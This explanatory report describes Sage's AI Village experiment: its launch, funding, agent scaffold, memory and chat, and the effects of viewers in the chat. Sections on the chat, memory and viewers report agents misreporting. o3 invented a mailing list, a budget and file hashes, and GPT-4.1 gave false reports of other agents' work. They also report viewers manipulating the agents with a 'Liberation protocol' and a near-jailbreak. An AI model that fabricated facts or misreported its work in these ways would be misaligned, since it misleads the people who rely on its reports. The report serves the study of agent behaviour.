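# Sage's Agent Village: the launch, design and aims of the 2025 experiment

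## The launch in April 2025 and what Sage wanted to show

The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which AI agents, each with its own computer, work for days or weeks on open-ended goals while anyone can watch in a web browser. Sage, a small US charity, started it in April 2025 with four agents and a single instruction to raise as much money for charity as they could. Sage first called the project the Agent Village. It is unrelated to the AI Village at the DEF CON security conference. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, counted 27 agents running eight hours a day in 2026.

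An AI agent and a chatbot can use the same language model. A chatbot answers a person's question, then does nothing until the person types again. An agent runs in a loop. The software around the model sends it a description of its situation and a list of possible actions, such as clicking a certain spot on the screen or posting a message. The model picks one, the software carries it out and takes a new screenshot, and the model picks again. In *How the AI Village works*, Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, stresses that agents run on the same models people use in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. He told the Indian science magazine Shaastra that the wider shift is from asking small questions to "handing off whole tasks".

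In 2023, two years before the Village launched, developers released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, open-ended agents that let a model set and pursue its own list of tasks. In *The AI Village*, a mid-2025 interview with Binksmith on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host Nathan Labenz recalled that those programs hadn't accomplished much and that people had probably lost interest in the approach as a result. By the time of the interview, people usually used agents more narrowly, with one person giving one agent one task, then looking at the result and deciding what to do next.

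Sage, whose stated mission is to build tools to make sense of the future, worked on forecasting and public information before the Agent Village. Its earlier tools included Fatebook, for recording and scoring one's own predictions, and Quantified Intuitions, for practising estimates. In October 2023 it added AI Digest, a website of interactive explainers about what AI systems can do. The site's stated reason for the format is that reading papers is no substitute for exploring real interactions with a model. By June 2025 it had ten explainers and demos, according to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, a funding application on the grants platform Manifund.

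The team had three members. Binksmith had left a PhD in human-computer interaction to work on Sage. Zak Miller, a former philosophy professor, built the first version of the Village and led the project. Shoshannah Tekofsky, a data scientist who had worked in the games industry, ran outreach and wrote explainers and blog posts.

### From a hundred agents to four

The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates beyond human control within a few years. Kokotajlo (2025) writes in *My pitch for the AI Village* that he proposed the idea to Sage in August 2024. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, he wanted a hundred agents, each with its own computer and goal, all streamed publicly.

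Sage tried a much smaller version, which kept the computers and the stream but cut the hundred agents to four and gave them a single goal to pursue together in a group chat. Money limited the scale. Kokotajlo noted that in June 2025 Sage had enough computing power to run four agents for two hours a day. The single goal also changed the character of the experiment, because agents with a common goal have to divide up the work and keep track of who is doing what, while agents with separate goals can ignore one another or get in one another's way. Sage's Manifund application still listed the larger ideas as things to try: a hundred agents, independent and possibly conflicting goals, and agents that could copy and merge themselves.

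The Village launched with four agents, two running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and two on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the revised version, labelled "new") and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google's first model in the Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April, according to AI Digest's timeline of the project. Sage's records differ by a day on the start date. According to Binksmith's FAQ, the Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025, but the timeline gives 2 April for the first goal.

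Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* described the first week. The agents searched the web and wrote Google Docs, and o1 made a comparison spreadsheet. They then chose Helen Keller International, a charity that works on nutrition and preventable blindness, opened a page on the donation site JustGiving and raised $300. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was posting updates on Twitter. Binksmith called the models "often highly incompetent" and GPT-4o the worst of them. For reasons Sage did not know, GPT-4o had been using a pause function on itself, at first for seconds, then for a minute, and most recently for twelve hours from the start of the day's session.

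Sage could have set the equally simple goal of making money for themselves, but it probably chose charity because the agents appear to have had no bank accounts, though this is an inference. Binksmith's launch post describes access to money as something to try in future, perhaps through bounties that viewers set for agents to complete, and in June Kokotajlo was still requesting "bank accounts of sorts" for them. JustGiving collects donations and passes them on, so the agents could run a fundraiser without holding or spending money. On 26 June Sage told the agents to compete for profit by opening rival merchandise stores.

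### Showing and telling

In the Manifund application, AI Digest sets out four principles for its explainers and demos. The first, viscerality, means showing rather than telling, preferably by letting people interact with a model's output. Informativeness means that what readers learn should be accurate and general enough to help them predict AI better. Importance means focusing on the capabilities likely to matter most for how advanced AI affects the world, such as agency, deception and the ability to speed up AI research. Immediacy means delivering as much as possible at the start and keeping things short.

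Sage wanted the Village to show three abilities it considered important: pursuing long-term, open-ended goals, acting on the real world through a computer, and dealing with other agents. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that he didn't think anyone else was just giving agents a goal and telling them to go away and do it. He also saw an advantage in making demos rather than products, because a demo doesn't have to work reliably to give people a glimpse of what products might do in six months or with a slightly better model. By that reasoning, GPT-4o was worth showing even though it fumbled, provided that viewers came back to see what replaced it.

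Making the experiment visceral was the easy part. Anyone could open the site, scroll back through the history and, in the early months, talk to the agents. The nearest commercial equivalent, OpenAI's Operator, cost $200 a month at the time, and users had to think of their own requests. Sage's wish for an audience also affected the engineering. When a reader suggested giving the agents a text-only browser, Sage replied that it would limit what capable agents could do on many websites and would be harder for visitors to follow than an ordinary screen.

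The format suits the aim of immediacy less well. The first month produced about 60 hours of activity across four screens and a chat, and very few policy advisers will sit through that. Sage wrote recaps and posted highlights, and Kokotajlo expected most people to learn about the Village through such stories and never visit the site. But somebody at Sage has to choose the stories, and the ones that spread widely are not necessarily typical of what the agents do. This makes it somewhat harder to achieve informativeness, which was supposed to guarantee that the lessons generalise.

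### From viewers to decisions

Sage ultimately wanted policymakers and the companies building the most advanced AI to make better decisions. It gave both groups extra weight but did not design the village mainly for either. It told donors that its audience was educated people already interested in AI, along with policy professionals in government and at think tanks. It aimed this broadly because the team had no particular expertise in policy and had received some advice that a broader audience would do more for policy in the long run.

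The application describes several ways good explainers could have an effect. Governments, above all the US government, respond to the news media, experts and public opinion, so informing those groups could influence governments indirectly. Some policymakers would come across the explainers anyway. People inside AI companies might also read them and change how their companies behave without government intervention, though Sage was less excited about this than about influencing governments.

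Sage had some evidence that its material reached such people. The UK civil service used two AI Digest pieces in its training on frontier AI, and a panel for US congressional staff included a video of the team demonstrating the Village. AI Digest's Twitter following rose from about 800 to about 3,800 in the two and a half months to early June 2025. The civil service example is probably the best evidence for the theory as a whole, since Sage had not written the material with policymakers in mind. But the two pieces were an older demo of an agent and the 2023 explainer *How fast is AI improving?*, so the example is evidence about the explainers rather than the Village. All of this evidence concerns reach, and none of it shows that the material changed a decision.

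AI Digest knew this was a weak point. It argued that the most important uses of its work might be brief and hard to detect, and gave the hypothetical example of a White House aide mentioning one of its charts in conversation and a top official later making a different decision. It therefore planned to collect anecdotes, weighted by importance, and to avoid chasing page views. That seems reasonable for this kind of project, but it means Sage could fail to influence anyone important for a long time without finding out.

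A commenter on Tekofsky's recap, who reported considerable experience pitching AI safety to policymakers, doubted that the Village was the best way to reach them. The commenter argued that plenty of existing work already demonstrated the same capabilities, and that policymakers might struggle to connect agents doing harmless things with the risks of AI. Given three minutes with an official, the commenter would show frightening demonstrations instead. In their view, a shortage of meetings, cold emails and advocacy in general was holding the work back, and more experiments and papers would not help with that.

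Binksmith answered that the Village "isn't an advocacy project" and was meant to help people better understand what AI can do and form their own views. He saw it primarily as a much more accessible presentation of current capabilities, not as novel research, which is why Sage ran one continuous Village rather than repeating the same run many times to compare results. He was glad that others did advocacy, but he thought it carried epistemic risks and that it was healthy for some projects to concentrate on explaining. He also suggested that an anecdote from the Village might fit into the commenter's slides.

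The commenter was not persuaded on the main point, arguing that a short pitch has no room to balance every argument and should be persuasive because the other side will not balance its own. On novelty, the commenter noted that agents had already built a society in Minecraft and that OpenAI's agents had learned to play hide-and-seek. Binksmith thought that people could learn more from agents pursuing real-world goals than from agents playing games, because such goals resemble white-collar work and bear more directly on whether AI could take over. He also said that reports about the Minecraft agents were massively exaggerated.

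Part of this disagreement is about what policymakers lack. If they already know roughly what AI agents can do but haven't felt any urgency, a frightening demo is a better use of the commenter's three minutes. But policymakers who have only ever used a chatbot may learn something from a week of watching agents blunder through a fundraiser that they couldn't learn from a slide. There is a little support for this second possibility. Kokotajlo passes on Tekofsky's impression that people with no prior interest in AI mostly say the Village makes it finally feel real, though this is second-hand and comes from the team itself.

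Informing and advocating are also harder to separate than Binksmith's reply suggests. Sage chose its topics by what it thought people needed to understand for AI to go well, which is a judgement about what matters. Kokotajlo, one of its main backers, went further. He funded the project because he expected a clearer view of AI to lead the public to the conclusion he hoped for, that the race to build superintelligence ought to end. He called his support a big bet on the truth. Someone with that hope can still present the agents honestly, and Sage does not ask viewers to reach his conclusion anywhere in its account of its method.

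### The money

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, recommended the largest early grant, $550,000 to Sage for AI Digest's public explainers and demos in general, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Sage's forecasting projects received the same amount separately. For the Village itself, the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, expected to give $100,000, and Kokotajlo announced a donation of the same size in June 2025. Joel Becker, who had a budget to allocate through Manifund, asked from the start that his money go to the Village and eventually gave $71,700.

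Sage wanted funding mostly to pay staff. Keeping AI Digest at its existing size for a year from May 2025 would cost $0.8 million, including about $50,000 to run models in the Village and other demos. With $1.5 million, Sage would add two researchers or engineers and publish faster. With $2.3 million, it would grow to nearly seven full-time posts and prepare to explain events during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. Running the Village around the clock would cost roughly another $500,000 a year on top of any of these budgets.

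Kokotajlo intended his $100,000 to extend the Village's running time from two hours a day to about eight, but the increase was gradual. According to AI Digest's timeline, the Village went to three hours in July 2025 and four in October. Kozobarich says it had reached eight in 2026. Sage also added agents. In spring 2025 it was spending about $3,700 a month on computing and infrastructure. About a year later, when Sage was running more than 15 agents for four hours a day, Binksmith put the monthly bill at around $10,000, which was less than three times as much money for at least seven times as many agent-hours.

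## How the agents, their computers and the group chat work

Each agent in the Village has its own computer, and the agents share a group chat. An agent can't see another agent's screen or read its memory. It learns what the others are doing from their chat messages, or from emails and documents they send it. Visitors to the website, unlike the agents, can view every agent's screen and memory.

### One turn of the loop

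The scaffold is the software that connects the models to their computers. Miller based it on a demo that Anthropic had released for computer use, in which a model views screenshots and clicks, types and scrolls. In 2025 each computer was a Linux virtual machine hosted on DigitalOcean. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the main principle was to interfere with the models as little as possible. Sage could have added rules and structure to suit GPT-4o, but these might have held back a stronger model a few weeks later.

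Each turn starts with a prompt. As Binksmith described it in June 2026, the prompt opens with text from Sage about the agent's situation, tools and current goal. The agent's memory follows, and then the latest events: new chat messages, the agent's recent actions, and the thoughts it wrote down as it took them. The model replies in a set format, naming a tool and giving details such as the coordinates of a click or the words of a message. The Village server carries out the instruction, and the next prompt includes the new screenshot.

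The 2025 version ran on the same cycle but had no goal reminder. Sage posted the goal in the chat once, at the start, so each agent presumably had to keep it in its own notes. Binksmith said the agents still kept to the first two goals throughout, though each lasted more than a month. While an agent was using its computer, it saw all the screenshots from that session so far. It also had a bash tool, which let it type commands to the operating system and get the results as text. The agents didn't use this much, though Binksmith thought they might sometimes have done better with it than with menus and buttons.

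Clicking was an obstacle because a model has to give a button's position in pixels to press it. The Claude models were fairly good at this, probably because Anthropic had trained them for it, but the older models from other companies often missed. Sage gave those models a function that returns a button's coordinates when the model describes it. Binksmith expected to remove the function at some point, but a year later Sage still instructed the Gemini agents to use it before every click.

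An agent can also describe an action without taking it. In 2025, an agent had to call a function to end its computer session. That May, Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sent more than 40 messages in a row announcing that it was about to stop, until Binksmith stepped in. The count comes from AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a day-by-day account by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

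### An email to an invented address

The loop can run smoothly even when the agent is attempting something impossible. During the fundraiser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors by email, reasoning that thanks encourage people to give again. Tekofsky says it went to its Gmail tab, wrote the whole message and then made up an address to send it to.

Each turn would have looked like ordinary progress. The model asks for a click on the Gmail tab, and the next screenshot shows Gmail. It asks the server to type the message and then an address, and both appear, with the address looking just like a real one. An agent can tell from a screenshot that it has missed a button or typed in the wrong box, but not whether a donor can be reached at the address it typed. Claude never considered whether it was able to do the task, and it seems to have treated the failure as a technical fault. A human had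 to point out that debugging could not make the address real.

On Day 35, in early May, the agents discovered that they had separate computers. Until then they had apparently thought they were all using one machine at the same time. They could have told otherwise from their own screenshots, because on a shared machine each agent would have seen the others' clicks and typing.

This kind of weakness surprised Binksmith more than the bad clicking. Unlike older models, the agents rarely repeated exactly the same failed action. He had also expected them to notice what they were bad at, write it down and find a way around it, but he had seen little of that.

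### Memory

A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once (its context window), and hours of screenshots and messages would eventually fill it. Sage therefore clears the recent history regularly and lets the agent decide what to keep.

Binksmith recalled that in mid-2025 an agent could add a line of text to its memory after each chat message or computer session. By June 2026, the scaffold encouraged the agent to use a "consolidate" tool after every 40 actions. The agent then got a prompt to note everything it wanted to remember from its current context. The scaffold added the note to the end of the existing memory and started a new session, in which the agent saw the updated memory but not the earlier history.

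These notes would eventually fill the context window too, so the agent has to rewrite its memory once it passes a certain length. Sage encourages it to keep as much as it can and rejects absurdly short rewrites. In both versions the model condenses the material itself, so a more capable model should lose less. The memory carries over from one goal to the next. Binksmith told Shaastra that these documents give a glimpse of the agents' "personalities", because each agent keeps track of different things.

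The agents lose some simple facts when they rewrite their memories. An agent might leave out its Twitter account, for example, and never tweet again. Sage later added a search tool for such cases. The agent asks a question about a range of dates, and another AI reads the full chat transcript for that period and answers. This only helps an agent that realises it has forgotten something. Kozobarich found that the agents often failed to use old records even when they could search them, and sometimes rediscovered lessons they had already written up.

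Losing the record of doubt is probably more damaging. Kozobarich points out that within a session an agent can compare a claim with its action log, but after several rewrites of its memory only the conclusion is left. A note that a problem "has been resolved" may have started as a guess, and the agent reading it the next day can't tell from the note alone. Memory can also preserve a mistaken explanation. While trying to run a merchandise store, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors and came to expect that its next misclick would be a system bug too.

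### What the chat adds, and how it fails

The chat lets the agents divide up work. During the fundraiser they split up the social media sites, with o1 taking Reddit, and made images for one another's accounts. But they also duplicated the work of tracking donations, and Reddit suspended o1 as a bot before it could post in its target communities.

An August 2025 contest to complete as many online games as possible provides better evidence that sharing information can help. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that agents announced which games they were beating and others copied them, ending up with higher totals than if they had played alone. When Sage repeated the goal without the shared information, the agents stuck with whichever game they had started first.

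The agents often wrote long Google Docs and then struggled to share them, when they could have posted the text directly in the chat. Binksmith suspected that mentioning their Google accounts in the prompt had encouraged this, and that the agents were also imitating human professionals. After he told them the practice was inefficient, they agreed to ban Google Docs, but then began writing documents in LibreOffice, an office program on their own computers, which made the files even harder to share.

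Sharing pictures was even harder. To show the other agents its artwork for a story, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried converting an image into a long string of text and pasting it into the chat, but the string was cut off. It then emailed a picture to all of them, and they ignored it.

One agent's false claim could mislead the others. In the spring and early summer of 2025 the agents were organising an event in San Francisco, where they hoped to tell their story to 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Claude took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed.

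Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, but the addresses it produced belonged to the agents and Sage's help desk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much the same and added three venues it had contacted. According to the day-by-day account, o3 reported hashes, codes calculated from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. Tekofsky estimates that every agent spent more than eight hours on the search, which fits four days at two hours a day.

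The chat and the memory system together made this worse. Once o3 had mentioned the list, the claim was in every agent's recent history, and agents that wrote it down would read it in later sessions as something they already knew. If one of them then asked the others, they would remember the list too, and their agreement looked like confirmation even though it all came from a single message. Tekofsky also blames sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what others tell them. Claude's empty file probably made the problem worse, since it gave the agents a file with the right name to find.

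Human correction doesn't always settle such cases. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. Their logs confirmed that they had searched for the document, but this was no evidence that it existed.

It's unclear whether the chat helps overall. In mid-2025 Binksmith thought a single agent might do as well as four, or at least work more cheaply, because it wouldn't have to coordinate with anyone. Sage has since given some Village goals to one agent working alone, and Tekofsky reports that it was typically about as effective as the whole group. Sage ran only a few of these trials, so the evidence is weak, but it doesn't suggest that the chat makes the agents much more productive. The chat does make their interactions visible, which was one reason for building the Village.

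By June 2026 Sage usually divided the chat into two rooms. The #best room held the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and the #rest room held the others. This let Sage watch the newest models without interference from weaker ones.

### Accounts, tools and the choice of screens

Sage gives each agent a Google Workspace account, which includes email and documents and lets it sign in to many other sites. Agents have used these accounts to join Twitter, Substack (a newsletter service) and Printful (a company that prints and ships merchandise). They can also install any program.

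In 2025 Sage withheld the Google passwords from the agents, because an agent might have typed one while viewers were watching the stream. According to the timeline on AI Digest, Gemini 2.5 Pro did accidentally tweet a password in June 2025 while looking for technical support. Without the passwords, an agent that Google had logged out had to ask for help. Some posted in the chat repeatedly, emailed the help desk and got other agents to email it too.

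Many websites try to keep bots out. Most of the agents couldn't pass tests that involved picking out traffic lights or buses, and the Claude models were often reluctant to tick a box saying they were not robots. Other sites required a phone number or proof of identity. Sage later gave the agents accounts on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and a way to publish websites with databases. The agents now have to request approval before contacting people who haven't written to them first.

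Sage preferred ordinary screens to a text-only browser, partly because viewers could follow them. This made the agents' work harder, because early 2025 models were particularly bad at clicking through graphical interfaces. An agent that could send email through a direct software connection might still get stuck in Gmail. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong places.

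A later agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, can't process images and works entirely through text commands, with a script for using Gmail. Binksmith says it manages pretty well, though it sometimes asks the others for help with graphical tasks. This suggests that an agent can get by without seeing a screen, but DeepSeek-V3.2 is newer than the models that struggled most, so it's unclear from its record how much those models would have gained from working in text.

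Making the village easy for viewers to follow may be another reason to keep the agents separate. Labenz suggested letting them read one another's memories or merge and split, which people cannot do. Binksmith was interested but noted that blurred identities and many parallel streams of activity would be harder to present to an audience.

### What the public can see

The website shows the agents' screens next to the chat. Visitors can watch live or replay old sessions, and they can read each agent's memory and reasoning. In 2025 Sage also streamed the village on Twitch, a live video site, but Binksmith recommended the website because it let people look at the memories.

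An AI model writes a summary of each day for people who don't want to watch for hours. Binksmith said in 2025 that these summaries were pretty good at spotting mistakes the agents had missed. However, Sage also shares the project's records with approved researchers as AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, and according to its documentation, the summaries contain errors because the summarising model does not see inside the computer sessions. The agents misreport events too, so the documentation advises researchers to check the agents' statements against the screenshots.

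The dataset contains about 1.14 million computer turns, 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries. Sage left out the exact prompts but may release them separately to researchers it has vetted. A dated log of scaffold changes helps readers avoid mistaking a new tool or instruction for a change in the agents' behaviour.

### New models, longer days and costs

Sage replaced models quickly in the first two months. The dates below are from the timeline on AI Digest.

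| Date in 2025 | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
| 16 April | o3 | o1 |
| 24 April | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) |
| 22 May | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| 23 May | Claude Opus 4 | o4-mini |

By late May, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only one of the original four agents still running. The newer GPT-4.1 stayed awake, unlike GPT-4o, but it gave false reports of what other agents were doing and abandoned tasks it had taken on, and Sage eventually asked it to go to sleep. Sage later added new models and seldom removed old ones, so the village grew from four agents to 27 by August 2026. Sage retired Grok 4, which couldn't use the tools, and o3, which had spread false information for months. An agent that leaves can return later with its memory intact.

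As the Village grew, the cost of running one agent for an hour fell from roughly $21 in spring 2025 to less than $8 in June 2026, based on Sage's monthly bill. Falling model prices probably explain part of the drop. Binksmith mentioned in 2025 that models kept getting cheaper, and Labenz pointed to a recent 80% cut in the price of o3.

The cost of the eight-hour day is less clear. A later version of the project's FAQ, in Sage's newsletter, AI Village, gives the longer running time but repeats the June figure of $10,000 a month. It also still refers to a 20-hour week, so Sage probably hadn't updated the cost. At the June rate per agent-hour, 27 agents running eight hours each weekday would cost about $36,000 a month, though the real figure depends heavily on which models Sage runs and what their developers charge.

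## What viewers did, and why the chat was closed to them

In the Village's first months, anyone watching could post in the agents' group chat. Viewers' messages appeared alongside the agents' own, and the agents often acted on them. Sage's staff also stepped in occasionally, so people were partly responsible for the results of the first two goals.

### The first fundraiser

According to Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*, the agents opened a JustGiving page for Helen Keller International and a Twitter account on the first day, and raised $257 in the first week, mostly from viewers. The $300 in Binksmith's launch post is probably a rounded or slightly later figure. One of the Claude models also made profile pictures with ChatGPT and let viewers vote for their favourite.

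Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work. It held a public question-and-answer session, sent a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people working out how to do the most good with their time and money. Meanwhile, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried and failed to set up a JustGiving page.

The agents later added a second charity, the Malaria Consortium, and aimed to raise $3,500 for each. They posted their last appeal on the forum, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, on 9 May, the final day of the campaign. By then they had raised $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for the Malaria Consortium, or 28% of their combined target. Tekofsky's recap gives the same totals, so the last appeal apparently brought in nothing. One reader replied to the appeal with advice not to donate through JustGiving.

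Sage's recap covers 30 days, but the timeline on AI Digest lists the fundraiser as days 1 to 38. The timeline counts calendar days from 2 April to 9 May, including weekends, when the agents were normally off. That period has 28 weekdays. The agents also ran on the weekend of 10 and 11 May to write their final report, which would bring the total to 30, though it's a guess that Tekofsky counted this way.

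The four agents ran for two hours a day over 30 days, which is 60 hours each and 240 in total. They raised $1,984, or about $8.27 per agent-hour. The timeline gives a running time of 66 hours, which lowers the figure to about $7.52. Both figures are less than half of what it cost to run an agent for an hour that spring.

When a reader asked about this, Sage replied that it had wanted to find out how well agents could do the task, not to show that they were an effective way to raise money. It thought they had done surprisingly well.

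Another reader asked how much of the money came from donors who just found the experiment funny. Sage hadn't asked the donors and didn't want to guess. The agents had told everyone they dealt with that they were AIs, which probably put some people off, and Reddit and Twitter had suspended them as bots. But an anonymous person with a donation page would have been less remarkable. Most of the first week's money came from spectators, so novelty was probably a large part of the appeal. The $8.27 an hour is therefore weak evidence of what the same agents could have raised from people who had never heard of them.

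### Help, distraction and trolling

Viewers were most useful when an agent was stuck on a problem a person could solve at a glance. They reminded the agents that they had no budget, coached them through the tests that websites use to keep out bots, and pointed out a broken sign-up form. In June, o3 kept sharing cut-off links that didn't work. According to an AI-written account on AI Digest, after dozens of attempts viewers taught the agents to paste links with Ctrl-V instead of typing them from memory.

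Much of the distraction came from people who seemed to mean no harm. Viewers encouraged the agents to take a break and play Wordle, and one urgently asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a version of the arcade game Arkanoid, Claude 3.5 Sonnet watched cat videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave maths lessons in Spanish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also spent a while looking for a connection between effective altruism (EA) and the video game company EA Sports.

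Tekofsky compares the agents to an overexcited colleague who will dive into whatever is in front of them. But the agents also lost focus without viewers. They often wrote reports and progress trackers until Sage urged them to do something else, and then they didn't really know what to do. So an hour spent on a stranger's holiday plans didn't necessarily replace an hour of useful fundraising.

Some viewers were clearly trying to lead the agents astray. During the fundraiser, they inspired an attempt to open a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography. In June, viewers spread a "Liberation protocol", and the agents spent hours on online documents about freeing AI consciousness, which were probably part of the same campaign. Another viewer promoted an esoteric productivity framework, which the AI-written timeline on AI Digest describes as a near-miss "jailbreak", an attempt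 to talk a model out of its normal rules. In the merchandise contest that followed, the agents fell for an elaborate story about surging squirrel stocks.

Some messages don't clearly belong to one of these groups. One viewer suggested that the agents keep personal diaries, and o3 did. This may have helped with the agents' poor memories or distracted them from the goal, and AI Digest leaves the question open.

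Sage introduced chat moderation, at least partly automatic, earlier than it had planned. Moderation can remove abuse, but only very strict moderation would have blocked a polite request for maths help, and the trolling in June and July shows that it did not stop deliberate disruption either. The larger problem was that the agents tended to treat any viewer's message as something to act on, even if it was unrelated to their goal.

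### The event in Dolores Park

People also helped choose the second goal. After the fundraiser, Sage let the agents decide what to do next, and they wanted to write an interactive story. Sage suggested that this was a bit modest for a team of frontier models. The agents then combined the story with an idea from Twitter and set out to celebrate it with 100 people in person.

AI Digest reports that the agents searched for a venue for 26 days and sent venues eight emails. One venue quoted $7,500, and o3 had made up the agents' budget. Claude Opus 4 then concluded that they would have to phone the Oakland library, which none of them could do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked Sage to make the call. Ten minutes later a viewer offered to do it, then pointed out that the agents could book online. Sage eventually told them to give up on venues and pick a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

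The agents also lost four days to the imaginary list of 93 contacts. Two days before the event, they believed nobody had confirmed, until Claude Opus 4 checked the sign-up form and found eight real replies. Sage provided someone to stream the event but told the agents to find their own host. Claude 3.7 Sonnet posted a request on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo answered it on 17 June, the day before the event.

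Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, read the story aloud from the agents' slides and counted the audience's votes on where the plot should go. When one choice led to a passage that made no sense, she told the agents in the chat and they fixed the slides while everyone waited. Sage counted 23 people, less than a quarter of the target.

Afterwards the agents went from one delivery site to another trying to order her a cheese pizza without a credit card. Meanwhile, a stranger from a running group offered the audience some leftover cheese pizzas. The agents had nothing to do with it, but someone who read only the chat could easily have credited them.

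The harder question is how much credit they deserve for the audience. In the comments on *My pitch for the AI Village*, someone from Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley popular with the AI safety community, objected that people from that community and neighbouring ones were acting as the agents' helpers, which undermined the point of the experiment. The commenter wanted to see whether the agents could send a cold email to someone who wasn't already in the know. The agents had asked to hold their event at Lighthaven, and it had declined, largely because success there would have felt more fake than at an ordinary venue. (It also wasn't a very good deal for Lighthaven.)

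Binksmith mostly agreed and said that Sage was trying out a closed chat. He thought the agents would be very unlikely to contact a place like Lighthaven without viewers suggesting it. But he didn't think all sympathetic help should be discounted, because asking people who are likely to say yes is a good strategy, and an agent that works this out for itself has shown some understanding of its situation. His impression was that the agents couldn't do this yet, though he was pretty uncertain.

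Schiavo's account supports the objection. She had spent much of the year working with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights. The audience was mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, and others interested in AI safety. She volunteered mainly out of curiosity, but also hoped to set a small precedent for people cooperating with AIs. She suspected that many others would have ignored the request as spam. When the agents proposed a follow-up picnic, she offered $100 for supplies and Eleos offered $250.

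Still, she answered a tweet Claude had written, on an account it had built up to more than 400 followers, and nobody in the chat recruited her. By Binksmith's standard, recruiting her was partly the agents' own success, although Sage had told them to look for a host and they don't seem to have aimed the tweet at people like her.

The agents still received this kind of help after the chat was closed. In June 2026 they organised another event in San Francisco, and this time Schiavo helped them from the first day. According to an AI-written summary on AI Digest, she proposed two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one they chose, did the shopping and ran the evening. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, fewer than had attended the event in the park. The newer agents did far more preparation, but the event depended at least as much on a friendly person who could sign documents and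 handle physical tasks.

### Why Sage closed the chat

Sage gives two dates for closing the chat. Tekofsky says it closed midway through the merchandise contest, which ran from 26 June to mid-July 2025, while Binksmith writes in the project's FAQ that viewers could post from April to August.

Both may be right. Sage probably closed the chat as a trial during the contest, reopened it for one or more of the agents' holidays and shut it for good in August. When the contest ended, Sage gave the agents a short holiday and told them, in a message published by AI Digest, that it had "re-opened up the chat" and that they did not need to follow viewers' suggestions. Viewers may also have been able to post during another holiday in mid-August, when the agents spent two days failing to share a link to a form until a human found the right address.

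Binksmith says Sage closed the chat to viewers because the agents had improved. The first models used computers so clumsily, and had so little idea what to do next, that they got almost nowhere without help. Newer models could soon work alone, and without viewers in the chat, Sage could be confident that the agents had come up with their strategies themselves.

He then softens this to "probably their own invention". The agents still read the internet, and people and outside AI agents email them advice, though he says this is infrequent and that newer agents often don't read their email. Sage's staff also still write in the chat. By mid-2026 they typically sent one message to start a goal and one to four more during the week.

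Closing the chat mainly helped Sage say more clearly who had done what. Tekofsky describes the agents' later achievements in 2025 as almost fully autonomous, including recruiting 39 people for an experiment and gaining 98 newsletter subscribers. She also includes $200 of merchandise sales, but these are weaker evidence of autonomy because viewers were in the chat for part of that contest. She notes that Village viewers were often the agents' audience and customers. After the closure, viewers could no longer give instructions in the chat, but they could still buy merchandise.

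By closing the chat, Sage gave up some of what it had wanted from the project. One of its principles was to let people interact with a model's output where possible, and a visitor who gets an answer from an agent presumably learns something that is harder to learn from a replay. Sage also lost much of its evidence about how agents deal with strangers. An agent doing real work in public will hear from people who want to help it, use it or trick it, and in the open chat the early models had been bad at telling these people apart. Newer models might do better, but that is hard to test without viewers in the chat.

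Closing the chat still made sense if Sage wanted to know what the agents would do on their own, since hundreds of strangers could otherwise tell them what to do. Sage could perhaps have run some goals with the chat open and some with it closed, as it briefly did with the holidays, and compared them.

### A second fundraiser, without viewers in the chat

In April 2026 Sage marked the Village's first anniversary with another fundraiser. Sage used the latest models and aimed to run them for a similar number of hours, but this time viewers could not post in the chat. The agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

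| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Agents' target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |

The 2025 figure for donors adds up the supporters of two charities, so it counts anyone who gave to both twice.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall in donations mainly to viewers, who had been the main donors in 2025 but were less excited to follow along in 2026. She thinks this was partly because they could no longer talk to the agents or help them. Agents were also less of a novelty, since many people were by then using them at work.

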